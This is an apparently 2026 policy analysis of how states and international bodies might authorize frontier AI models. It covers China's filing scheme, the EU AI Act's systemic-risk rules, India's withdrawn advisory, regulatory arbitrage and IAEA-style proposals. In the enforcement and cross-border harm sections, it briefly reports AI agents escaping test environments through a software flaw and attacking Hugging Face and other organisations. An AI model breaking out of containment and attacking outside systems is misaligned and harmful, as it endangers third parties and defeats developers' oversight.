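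By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local offices had registered another 435 applications that use filed models. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* adds 48 filed services for January and February 2026, and another of its notices with the same title adds 72 for March and April, bringing the total to 868. Beijing had 216 filed services by late February, and GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that one-on-one guidance from officials had cut the average filing time there to two months.

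Two months is much shorter than the FDA's 11-month median for new drugs, but the comparison makes the CAC look more efficient than it is. Its officials mostly check what a service tells its users, and few of the 868 services can be frontier models. An authority that handled only a few frontier models a year could, and would need to, spend much more time on each.

The CAC also acts against products already in use. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, about 16 times the number of filed services. The figure covers many kinds of violation, so it is not a count of services that skipped the filing, but it suggests that the filing list covers only a small part of what Chinese users encounter. The digest also notes that seven generative AI services that run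 directly on phones have completed filing, so moving a model off the company's servers does not exempt it from the scheme.

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model of any size, use it internally to write code or design its successor, and sell access only to customers abroad, all without a filing. Other Chinese laws, such as those on data or national security, might still apply. The filing scheme has nothing like the training authorization in *Certified Safe*, and it does little to protect foreigners who use Chinese models.

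Under Article 20 of the Measures, if a service offered in China from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Few governments can block foreign services to the same degree. A democracy that wanted to copy China's authorization requirement would have to depend more on fines, app stores and the developer's wish to stay in business there.

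### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act regulates most AI by its use, such as scoring loan applicants. It treats the most capable models separately, as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", because their risks arise before anyone has chosen a use for them. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a jet engine that could go into a civilian or a military aircraft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in Anthropic's framework of June 2026. The Commission can also designate a model that used fewer.

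A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will do so. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice can arrive before training ends. The developer can argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it whom officials can contact.

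Article 55 contains the main safety duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among these risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed.

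The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model itself through an interface or by examining the source code. It can then ask the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act words these measures as requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

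Under the AI Act, a developer that has notified the Commission, done its evaluations and written its documents can release a model without waiting for a reply. If the AI Office is understaffed or slow, the model can still go on sale, whereas in China the service would stay off the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) states that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Act's exclusion of research and testing before a model reaches the market leaves some doubt about that power, and even if the Commission has it, the Act does not make a good result a condition of release.

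The rules could still work like a licence in two situations. First, if the Commission made a developer withdraw a model and allowed it back on the market only after certain fixes, the developer would need official consent to sell it, much as Anthropic did in June. Second, even without a formal measure, a developer that expects a recall might show its model to the AI Office first and delay the European launch until officials seem satisfied. The threat of official action would then control the release, as it apparently did when OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in the United States.

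This power has more safeguards against misuse than Washington's did. The Act sets out what a developer must do and gives it a right to be heard, and a developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. These safeguards also make the process slower. An American export letter took effect in 90 minutes, while the Commission was still assessing written replies more than three months after its first formal requests for information.

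### Enforcement up to December 2026

The new powers got an early test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that on 31 July the Commission presented an enforcement team with 38 additional staff for the AI Office. According to AP, their task is to monitor companies ranging from new firms to American and Chinese giants.

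The AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler represents such providers in the EU, and he had found the supervision very cooperative until then.

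The Commission's tone soon hardened. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over particular incidents. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the questions were needed because the Commission still lacked an overall picture, despite the companies' incident reports, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

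That remark exposes a weakness in any scheme that relies on developers to report incidents. Fining a company for hiding incidents cannot make it report one it has not noticed. Giving outside evaluators access might help more, provided they can see the logs.

The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. At that point it had not fined either company, found a violation, or restricted a model.

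It may also lack jurisdiction. In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but covers tests under real-world conditions. The companies did not intend their tests to reach the real world. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* believes the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

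The official's reading is sensible as policy, but it interprets the text too broadly, because attacking a website is not really a way of offering a model for sale. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. A company that already sells a model in Europe therefore arguably has to control what happens when it tests that model at home. The argument is much weaker for a model the company has never released. A European court will probably have to settle this if the Commission goes ahead.

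### India's two-week permission rule

India tried a much simpler authorization requirement in March 2024, after an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot about Prime Minister Narendra Modi angered the government. In an advisory on 1 March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms to get explicit government permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to users in India. The advisory did not specify a test, a deadline for decisions, or a procedure for applying.

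Start-up founders and investors protested, and within days a minister said the rule was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could create such a duty under existing law. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and instead asked platforms to label unreliable models.

India's government dropped its permission requirement before anyone could learn whether it would have made models safer. The advisory covered under-tested or unreliable models, which could have meant almost any release, since developers call their early models under-tested and no current model is fully reliable. India also had no office to grant permission, whereas China had a regulator with local branches, which had handled filings for recommendation algorithms since 2022.

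### Harm from models that stay outside

Suppose a well-run European authority refuses to authorize Kestrel, the imaginary model from country A. The refusal restricts the developer's sales in Europe but not elsewhere. If the developer has published the weights, the authority could order European hosting sites to remove the files, but Europeans could still download copies from servers abroad. Even if the weights stay secret, someone in A can use Kestrel to write malware and send it to a hospital in Lyon, or to design a pathogen that spreads across borders.

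*International Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argues that national rules are not enough, in large part because no country has a monopoly on AI development and dangerous systems built under laxer rules can affect the whole world. It also describes a partial remedy, the "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules everywhere because maintaining two versions of a product costs more. This remedy depends on the developer wanting European customers.

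The summer's incidents went further than this argument, since they did not need a malicious user. According to Hardwareluxx, an OpenAI agent used a previously unknown flaw in internal software to get from its test environment to the open internet, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found the three break-ins. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen told her scientific advisers in October that escaped agents had attacked European websites as well as American and Australian ones. A rule about who may sell a model in Europe would not have stopped an agent that was still in a laboratory.

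A refusal can even leave a state more vulnerable to cyberattacks, because attackers abroad can still use the model while the state's own banks, hospitals and software firms cannot use it to find and repair their weaknesses. Europe had a mild version of this problem in the spring of 2026, because of Anthropic's choice of partners rather than a European refusal. A month after Mythos Preview was announced, European regulators, banks and security specialists still lacked full access to it, according to *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. An authority could reduce the damage by refusing general release but allowing vetted defenders to use the model, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5 in late June. The developer and its home government would still have to agree to supply them.

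## Regulatory arbitrage: when a developer can escape a national rule

A common argument for international AI rules is that developers will leave any country that regulates them strictly. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* gives the usual version, in which a developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome may move its work to a country with fewer rules, and avoiding safety rules can become a competitive advantage. The article compares such developers to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax, but it gives no example of a developer that has moved. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists arbitrage as one of four reasons for states to regulate AI together, along with cross-border harm, uneven capacity to govern, and the need for compatible rules.

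If the regulatory arbitrage argument is right, a country that required permission to release a frontier model would drive away the developers it most wanted to control.

### What counts as arbitrage

In regulatory arbitrage, a developer escapes a strict state's rules but keeps that state's benefits, as when Kestrel's developer moves from country A to country C and still sells to customers in A. Three other things can look similar:

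- **Withdrawal.** The developer stops serving A. It avoids A's rules but gives up A's customers.
- **Open evasion.** The developer sells Kestrel in A without the permission that A's law requires. It is breaking the law and hoping that A cannot catch or punish it.
- **Regulatory competition.** Country C cuts its requirements to attract developers. This is something states do, and it can create the gap that a developer exploits, but gaps also exist between states that never meant to compete.

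The literature uses different terms for regulatory arbitrage and related conduct. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) uses "evasion" for moving an activity abroad in the hope of still supplying the original customers, which this section calls arbitrage. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. This includes moving abroad, but also steps a firm can take at home, such as presenting commercial work as research to use the AI Act's exemption for science. The paper compares this to Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a research exemption from international whaling rules. Common rules would not prevent such misuse of an exemption if every state adopted the same one.

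### Four premises and a worked example

The argument that national authorization fails because of arbitrage needs four premises:

1. Rules differ enough in cost for a developer to care.
2. The developer can move the regulated activity.
3. It keeps its customers in the strict state after it moves.
4. States respond by lowering their rules.

A developer might escape a strict state's rules even if no government changed its law. Individual escapes lead to a race to the bottom only if the fourth premise also holds.

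Suppose a developer is based in a strict state and earns 100, of which 30 comes from customers there. Complying with that state's rules costs 12, and moving abroad costs 5. The developer's best choice depends on what the state regulates.

| What the strict state regulates | Stay and comply | Move, but keep selling there | Stop selling there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Development on its territory | 88 | 95 | No escape from the rule |
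| Sales to its customers, worth 30 | 88 | 83 | 70 |
| Sales to its customers, worth 8 | 88 | 83 | 92 |

Under a rule about development, the developer moves because moving costs 5 and complying costs 12. Under a rule about sales, a developer that moves pays for the move and still has to comply. It can avoid the rule only by giving up the market, which makes sense if the market is worth less than 12. A country with a large market can therefore impose a costly requirement on developers anywhere, while a country with a small market may lose the product.

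A state could also regulate both development and sales. To escape the rules, the developer would then have to move and stop selling there. If the state's customers are worth 8, escaping leaves the developer with 87, while complying leaves it with 88. On these figures, home-state control gives a small country just enough extra leverage to keep the developer, but only because the developer started there.

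The moving cost of 5 might cover lawyers and a new office. A developer could also lose access to advanced chips, engineers who refuse to emigrate, or customers in allied countries that distrust its new home. If these further losses exceed 7, staying is the better choice under the development rule. With a further loss of 10, for example, moving yields 85 and staying yields 88.

The compliance cost of 12 may also be too low, because the state can refuse authorization. Suppose the developer expects a one in five chance of refusal. If the state controls worldwide release, staying is worth 68 on average, since a refusal eliminates all revenue. If the state controls only its own market, complying is worth 82, because the developer keeps its 70 from other countries even after a refusal. Home-state control therefore gives a developer a much stronger reason to leave before it applies, and that reason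 is strongest for a developer that expects to be refused.

### What compliance costs and what can move

Yew and colleagues collect estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems or models, or raise development costs by up to 17%. The first figure would hardly matter to a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run, but a 17% increase would. Both estimates predate enforcement of the Act's rules for frontier models, and neither is a good measure of the burden of an authorization regime, which would probably come mainly from delay.

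Rules clearly differ between countries. Fritz and Giardini, who oversee the Digital Policy Alert tracker, counted more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in one year, and they find that governments agree on principles but diverge when they turn them into rules. Uncertainty about how the rules apply makes compliance more expensive. According to FII Institute (2026), the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to count as high-risk under the AI Act, but one study found that nearly a third of European AI start-ups thought theirs would, and 40% were unsure. Large companies can pay specialists to work out their obligations in dozens of countries, but small ones often cannot. A small developer may therefore have more reason to move, even if it has fewer resources to do so.

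Computation is the easiest part of development to relocate. Lancieri and colleagues cite Google Books as a precedent. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and then offered the finished service to Europeans. It avoided liability in the EU because the copying took place elsewhere. An AI developer might try the same with training data. The AI Act requires the developer to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but lawyers have not settled whether that law covers training outside the EU. If it does not, a developer could engage in arbitrage by training elsewhere and selling the model in Europe.

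Chinese developers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, have reportedly trained models in South-East Asian data centres, where they can rent Nvidia chips that American export controls keep out of China. This is also arbitrage, but the rule they avoid is an American restriction on hardware. They must still file a finished model with regulators before offering it to the Chinese public. Offshore training is therefore good evidence that a state cannot rely on the location of a training run to control who trains models, but it does little to show that developers can escape a rule about release.

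### Manus and the limits of moving a company

Moving a whole company is harder, as the start-up Manus found. Manus makes an AI agent that can research a topic on the web and write a report, so it is not clearly a frontier developer, but it did almost everything a company can to change its nationality.

Manus's parent company started in Beijing, released the AI agent in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the US Treasury began looking into whether the investment broke financial regulations. In July, according to Fortune (2026), the company announced that it had moved its office to Singapore. Capacity reports that it placed itself under a Cayman Islands holding company, moved about 40 of its roughly 120 employees and let the others go. By December its annualised revenue had passed $100 million and Meta had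 bought it for around $2 billion.

The Chinese commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January 2026, which The Wire China (2026) described as an investigation into compliance with export control and overseas investment laws. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that in March officials called the two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the decision came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Meta and Manus unwound the deal over the summer. According to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026), by September the founders were running Manus as an independent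 company again, but its ownership was still unsettled.

The move looks like an attempt at arbitrage, because Manus retained technology and engineers from China and used its Singaporean status to take part in the American market. But strict AI rules were probably not the main reason for it. Nobody knows how many Chinese-founded start-ups have moved to Singapore, but Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) explains that such companies often cut their domestic ties to protect themselves from tensions between Washington and Beijing, and that Singapore attracts them with low taxes, a low American tariff and good relations with both governments.

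Manus kept its customers and its sales grew after it left China, but it could not sell itself to Meta because, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, China claimed authority over strategically important technology that Chinese engineers had developed there. A state that regulates technology by its origin can still apply its rules to a company that has moved abroad, so a developer can escape them only by leaving before it builds anything valuable.

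This claim worked partly because the founders returned to Beijing when officials summoned them. A government that could not stop people from leaving would have had less leverage. China also used its power to block a sale and did not try to stop Manus from serving users abroad. The case therefore supports the idea that a home state can make relocation very expensive, but it is weaker evidence about whether a home state could stop a company that has moved abroad from releasing a model.

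### Keeping customers after a move

The EU's AI Act applies to a developer that moves abroad if it still sells in the EU, and the Act also covers systems run outside the EU if people use their output inside it. Yew and colleagues think firms could still find gaps. A company might run its model abroad, have an employee there use the model's advice to make a decision about someone in the EU, and then argue that only a human decision reaches the EU. This might help a firm that screens European job applicants from abroad, but it would not help a frontier developer whose European customers want to use the model themselves.

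Courts do not always accept arguments about location. When Google faced claims under an Illinois law on biometric data, it argued that its conduct was outside the state's reach because it had happened on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address. As of 2025, Yew and colleagues had found little documented avoision of the AI Act and relied mostly on examples from other laws. Firms were still working out how to respond, so the scarcity of documented cases is weak evidence that they will not try.

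Published weights are the main exception, since people in the strict country can download them from abroad. This counts as arbitrage only if the developer gains from those users, for instance because they improve its software or build products around it.

### Products that companies keep out of Europe

Apple and Meta have both withheld some of their latest AI models from Europe and, according to Lancieri and colleagues, gave the unpredictability of European regulation as the reason. The FII Institute writes that the largest open-source provider held back releases in the EU in 2024 and 2025. It also cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays and a third said they had removed features to comply.

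None of these cases shows a developer keeping the benefits of the European market while avoiding its rules, though commentators sometimes offer them as proof of arbitrage. A company that keeps a product out of Europe avoids the rules but loses its European sales, as the developer in the example does when it gives up a market worth 8. A late launch is a temporary withdrawal, and removing a feature to satisfy a rule is compliance. Europeans may reasonably regret all three, since they get worse products or get them later.

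The figures are also a poor measure of the AI Act's effects. The survey includes British developers, who are outside the EU. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and its duties took effect in stages, so companies that held back products that year were responding either to other laws or to rules they expected. A company may also withhold a product to put pressure on the regulator. Lancieri and colleagues treat the decisions by Apple and Meta as unilateral threats that accompany lobbying, and a company can drop such a threat as soon as it gets what it wants.

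Fritz and Giardini warn that diverging rules could lead more firms to exclude whole markets. This seems more likely to happen to a small country with its own authorization regime than to the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) puts the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more. If a developer's EU sales are worth 15 out of a worldwide total of 100 and compliance costs 12, the developer is still slightly better off staying in the EU.

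### The Brussels effect

Strict rules can also spread through the Brussels effect, a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Siegmann and Anderljung studied whether the AI Act, then a proposal, would have this effect. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies voluntarily follow EU rules outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it chooses between selling the EU version everywhere and maintaining a separate version for other markets. Selling one version makes sense when the business it loses elsewhere, plus any added cost of serving customers there to EU standards, is less than the cost of maintaining two.

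In the worked example, the developer earns 70 outside the strict state. Suppose that customers outside that state dislike the extra safeguards, and the developer would lose 3 by selling them the compliant version. If a second version costs 5 to maintain, the developer does better by selling the compliant version everywhere, because it earns 67 outside the strict state rather than 65. If a second version costs only 1, the developer earns 69 there by keeping both, and only customers in the strict state get the extra safeguards.

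Siegmann and Anderljung identify five conditions that make a de facto effect more likely:

- The EU market is large, and a few multinational companies serve it.
- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere in at least some respects.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to enforce them.
- Customers and companies do not react much to the added cost or lower quality.
- Separate versions are expensive, especially if compliance requires a change early in development.

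They expected some effect for general-purpose models, depending on whether the final Act covered them and whether companies would have to change how they trained the models. The Act does cover them, and several of its duties are hard to confine to one region. A developer that tests Kestrel for dangerous abilities to comply with the Act also learns about the model Americans use, because it is the same model. Securing the weights against theft likewise protects people everywhere from anyone who might steal them. A filter on certain answers is easier to confine, because a company can switch it on for users in France and off for users in Brazil.

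However, Siegmann and Anderljung thought that the Act's prohibitions would generally not spread beyond the EU, because they remove a product from the EU but leave the company free to sell it elsewhere. A refusal to authorize a model would work the same way. A strict state's testing requirements can therefore spread more easily than its decisions about which models to authorize.

The evidence since 2022 is mixed. The strongest precedent is the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. One study that Siegmann and Anderljung cite found that 58% of popular websites gave Americans both the GDPR right to have their data deleted and the right to take it elsewhere. Apple put USB-C sockets on new iPhones worldwide after the EU required them. In AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's Code of Practice and stayed in the market while the Commission threatened recalls, which suggests that they consider access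 to Europe worth the burden of complying. But both companies already tested their models, so this does not show that EU law changed what they do elsewhere.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face for signs of the AI Act's influence. By early September 2026, 1,394 English descriptions of models, datasets and applications mentioned the Act. In 1,128 of these, the mention was a short statement about who is responsible for compliance, with little about how to comply. This is modest evidence that developers know about the Act. The count may miss some real changes, because a developer could comply without naming the Act.

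### How states respond

Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a game between governments and companies. In the local version, a government first decides whether to regulate conduct on its territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while trying to keep their customers. If they move, the government can tolerate the move or extend its law to conduct abroad. The game can end in no regulation, general compliance, withdrawal, or a mix in which some companies comply and others escape.

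They think escape is fairly rare, even for digital products, partly because companies expect governments to respond. For example, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which made American companies hand over data wherever they kept it. American and European competition authorities likewise began to pursue foreign cartels that raised prices in the authorities' own markets.

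The global version also involves rivalry between states. A company can reward a permissive country with jobs and investment, which gives that country a reason to stay permissive while other countries bear the harm. In the article's example, Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, which prompted Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its incentives. Rivalry can also push governments towards rules that shut out foreign companies. The article derives four possible results.

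| Global outcome | When it arises | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several local regimes | States tolerate some arbitrage, and companies can adapt products cheaply | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Differences between rules are costly, and states want similar things | Competition policy |
| One state's rules spread (the Brussels effect) | Companies prefer one product worldwide, and other states do not object | Phone chargers |
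| Fragmentation | States insist on their own rules despite the cost | Online content rules |

For AI, the authors predict fragmentation with occasional cooperation among allies, rather than broad harmonisation or a Brussels effect, because governments care too much about the technology to let a foreign regulator set the terms. The model shows which moves are open to whom, but it contains no numbers, so it cannot be used to estimate how often each result will occur, and the forecast rests on the authors' judgement of what governments want.

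Events in 2026 support much of that judgement. The United States cut off foreigners' access to two American models, and China blocked an American purchase of a company that had already left China. Neither government loosened its rules to satisfy a company. Another of Lancieri and colleagues' expectations has held up less well. In a shorter article on the same research, they described President Trump's January 2025 order, which rescinded several earlier safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations to the United States. A company that did so would have come within reach of the June 2026 directive, a risk that few people would have considered when comparing the written rules.

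Some evidence supports the premise that states lower their rules. According to Lancieri and colleagues, technology companies used the innovation race to press California's governor into vetoing SB 1047. They also point to a 2024 report, commissioned by the president of the European Commission, that called the GDPR and the AI Act too complex and restrictive and recommended reform to improve competitiveness. No company had to move for this pressure to work, so counting relocations will understate the influence of arbitrage on law. But weakening a rule does not always make it worse. India had good reasons to drop its two-week permission requirement, regardless of what the start-ups threatened.

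Companies sometimes lobby for stricter rules too. A multinational that already follows EU rules everywhere may ask other governments to impose them on its local competitors. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this plausible for AI, but they found only one earlier EU regulation for which researchers had demonstrated it, an environmental management scheme.

The June directive gave American developers an obvious reason to consider leaving. Anthropic negotiated and OpenAI waited, and neither appears to have moved any frontier work abroad in response. A move would have been difficult. The directive barred foreigners from using the two models, so Anthropic could not have escaped it by having Canadian engineers run the models in Toronto. It could have planned to build later models in Canada, but it would have needed to persuade its staff to go and to obtain chips that American export law also controls.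 A European customer can switch to a non-American model much more easily, but the American developer then loses business and remains subject to the directive.

New companies are harder to judge. A founder who has not yet hired engineers or bought chips can choose a permissive country at little cost, and nobody will record the choice as a departure. If authorization does drive development abroad, the effect may appear first in where people start companies.

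## Authorization by an international body: licensing firms, certifying states or limiting development by treaty

A developer can escape a strict regulator only if some other country will host it. If every country with enough chips and engineers enforced the same rules, Kestrel's developer would gain little by moving from A to C. Since 2023, several proposals have called for an international body to achieve this, but they differ on what the body should authorize.

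OpenAI suggested an agency that would inspect the most advanced projects directly. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed that an international organisation certify states and leave the regulation of developers to their own governments. Two other proposals would stop most frontier development. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed confining frontier development to one international laboratory. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead. MIRI wants to halt development until researchers know how to control AI far more capable than people.

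| Design | Who needs permission | Who inspects | Main sanction | Who can block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency with direct oversight | Developers above a set capability or amount of computation | The agency | Limits on deployment | The agency, under voting rules that OpenAI left open |
| Jurisdictional certification | States | The organisation inspects states; states inspect developers | Members refuse AI imports from an uncertified state | The organisation can refuse a certificate; each state can refuse a model |
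| MAGIC | Nobody else may train above the threshold | Member states, mainly through cloud companies | A ban on large training runs, and chip export controls | The members, under a treaty still to be written |
| MIRI's draft | Developers planning medium-sized training runs | American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Export controls, economic sanctions and, in the end, disruption of the project | The United States and China, each alone |

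### An agency like the IAEA

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee every project above a set level of capability or resources. It could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It could also restrict deployment, which would make it a global licensing authority.

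National regulators, not the IAEA, decide whether a company may build or run a nuclear reactor. The IAEA publishes safety standards and will review a plant at a state's request, but it cannot close one. Its safeguards check what states do with nuclear material. A state declares its material and where it is held, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. If they conclude that the state has broken its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

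Scher and colleagues count over 700 declared facilities under IAEA monitoring. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties. It requires those without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but leaves the details of inspection to a separate agreement between each state and the agency. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, acquired nuclear weapons, and so did North Korea, a former member.

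An agency modelled closely on the IAEA would therefore check on states and leave the decision about Kestrel to A's regulator. It would also need something to measure. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and they know roughly how much a bomb requires. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip, but Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training computation produces a dangerous model. The same chips can also be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would have to find out how the chips are being used as well as count them.

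Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, separated several jobs that the phrase "an IAEA for AI" tends to run together. They described four possible institutions:

- a commission that assesses the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate;
- a governance organisation that sets standards, helps states apply them and perhaps monitors compliance;
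- a partnership with industry that gives more countries access to advanced AI;
- a joint project for research on AI safety.

Only the governance organisation would have much to do with authorization. Its monitoring could range from collecting states' own reports, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspecting large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on. Of the proposed bodies, governments have come closest to creating the commission, which would have no power to restrict any country's industry. The UN's scientific panel on AI released its first thematic brief, on safety and loss of human control, in September 2026.

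An agency that licensed Kestrel itself would go well beyond the nuclear precedent. Its advantage is that no member state could undercut its decision. But an international agency has no police, so A would still have to outlaw unlicensed releases, and its courts would have to enforce a decision by foreign officials against its own company, possibly its most valuable one. Many governments would find it easier to run their own regulator and let outsiders check its work.

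### Certifying states instead of developers

Jurisdictional certification takes that easier route. Trager and colleagues called their certifying body the International AI Organization. The scheme relies on trade to bring states in, and with countries A, B and C it would work like this:

1. Members agree on what a national regulator must do, for example test frontier models before release and have the power to block them.
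2. The organisation audits all three countries. A and B pass. C has no regulator and fails.
3. A and B stop importing AI products from C, and goods that C's industry made with the help of AI. They may also stop selling it advanced chips.
4. C's developers lose their customers in A and B. They either move to a certified country, where a regulator is waiting, or press their own government to create one.
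5. C applies for certification if the lost trade is worth more than the cost of regulating.

Suppose C's AI industry earns 100, and certification would cost it 10. If sales to members make up only 5 of those earnings, C does better outside the scheme, with 95 rather than 90. If they make up 30, C would keep only 70 outside the scheme but 90 inside, so it joins. The scheme therefore puts little pressure on C until sales to members exceed 10, and each new member makes it more expensive to stay out.

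The sanction also harms the members that impose it. If A makes a model as good as C's, B can easily switch suppliers. But if C makes the best model in the world, B has to do without it while everyone outside the club keeps using it. Each member would therefore prefer to leave enforcement to the others. To deal with this, Trager and colleagues suggested making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that keeps buying from C loses its own certificate.

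The threat of an import ban is credible against a small exporter but much less so against the United States. When Washington cut Europeans off from Fable 5 in June 2026, the European Commission asked for fair treatment of partners. It is hard to imagine the Commission imposing a similar loss on Europe a few months later to punish the United States for lacking a licensing law. Like any refusal of market access, an import ban would also leave Europeans exposed to misuse of the model from abroad, so it is useful almost entirely as a way to change what the exporting state does.

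Control over chips might give members better leverage than access to their customers does, because a few countries dominate chip production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes denying advanced chips to states without certified regulation. That would hurt a country that imports its chips and wants to build frontier models, but it would be hard to use against the United States, whose companies design most of these chips.

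### What aviation, shipping and banking suggest

Trager and colleagues modelled their proposed organisation on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. All three review how states regulate, but none works as neatly as the proposal requires.

Ho and colleagues compare an AI import ban to the way states keep out flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. In practice, ICAO audits national aviation authorities, and other governments decide whether to restrict flights. The FAA assesses foreign authorities itself and, if one fails, stops that country's airlines from adding flights to the United States. The EU publishes a list of airlines banned from its airspace, which sometimes includes every airline from a country. These sanctions work well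 because international airlines need to land in other countries, large markets are hard to avoid, and passengers can usually choose another carrier. They also physically keep unsafe aircraft out, which an import ban cannot do with an AI model.

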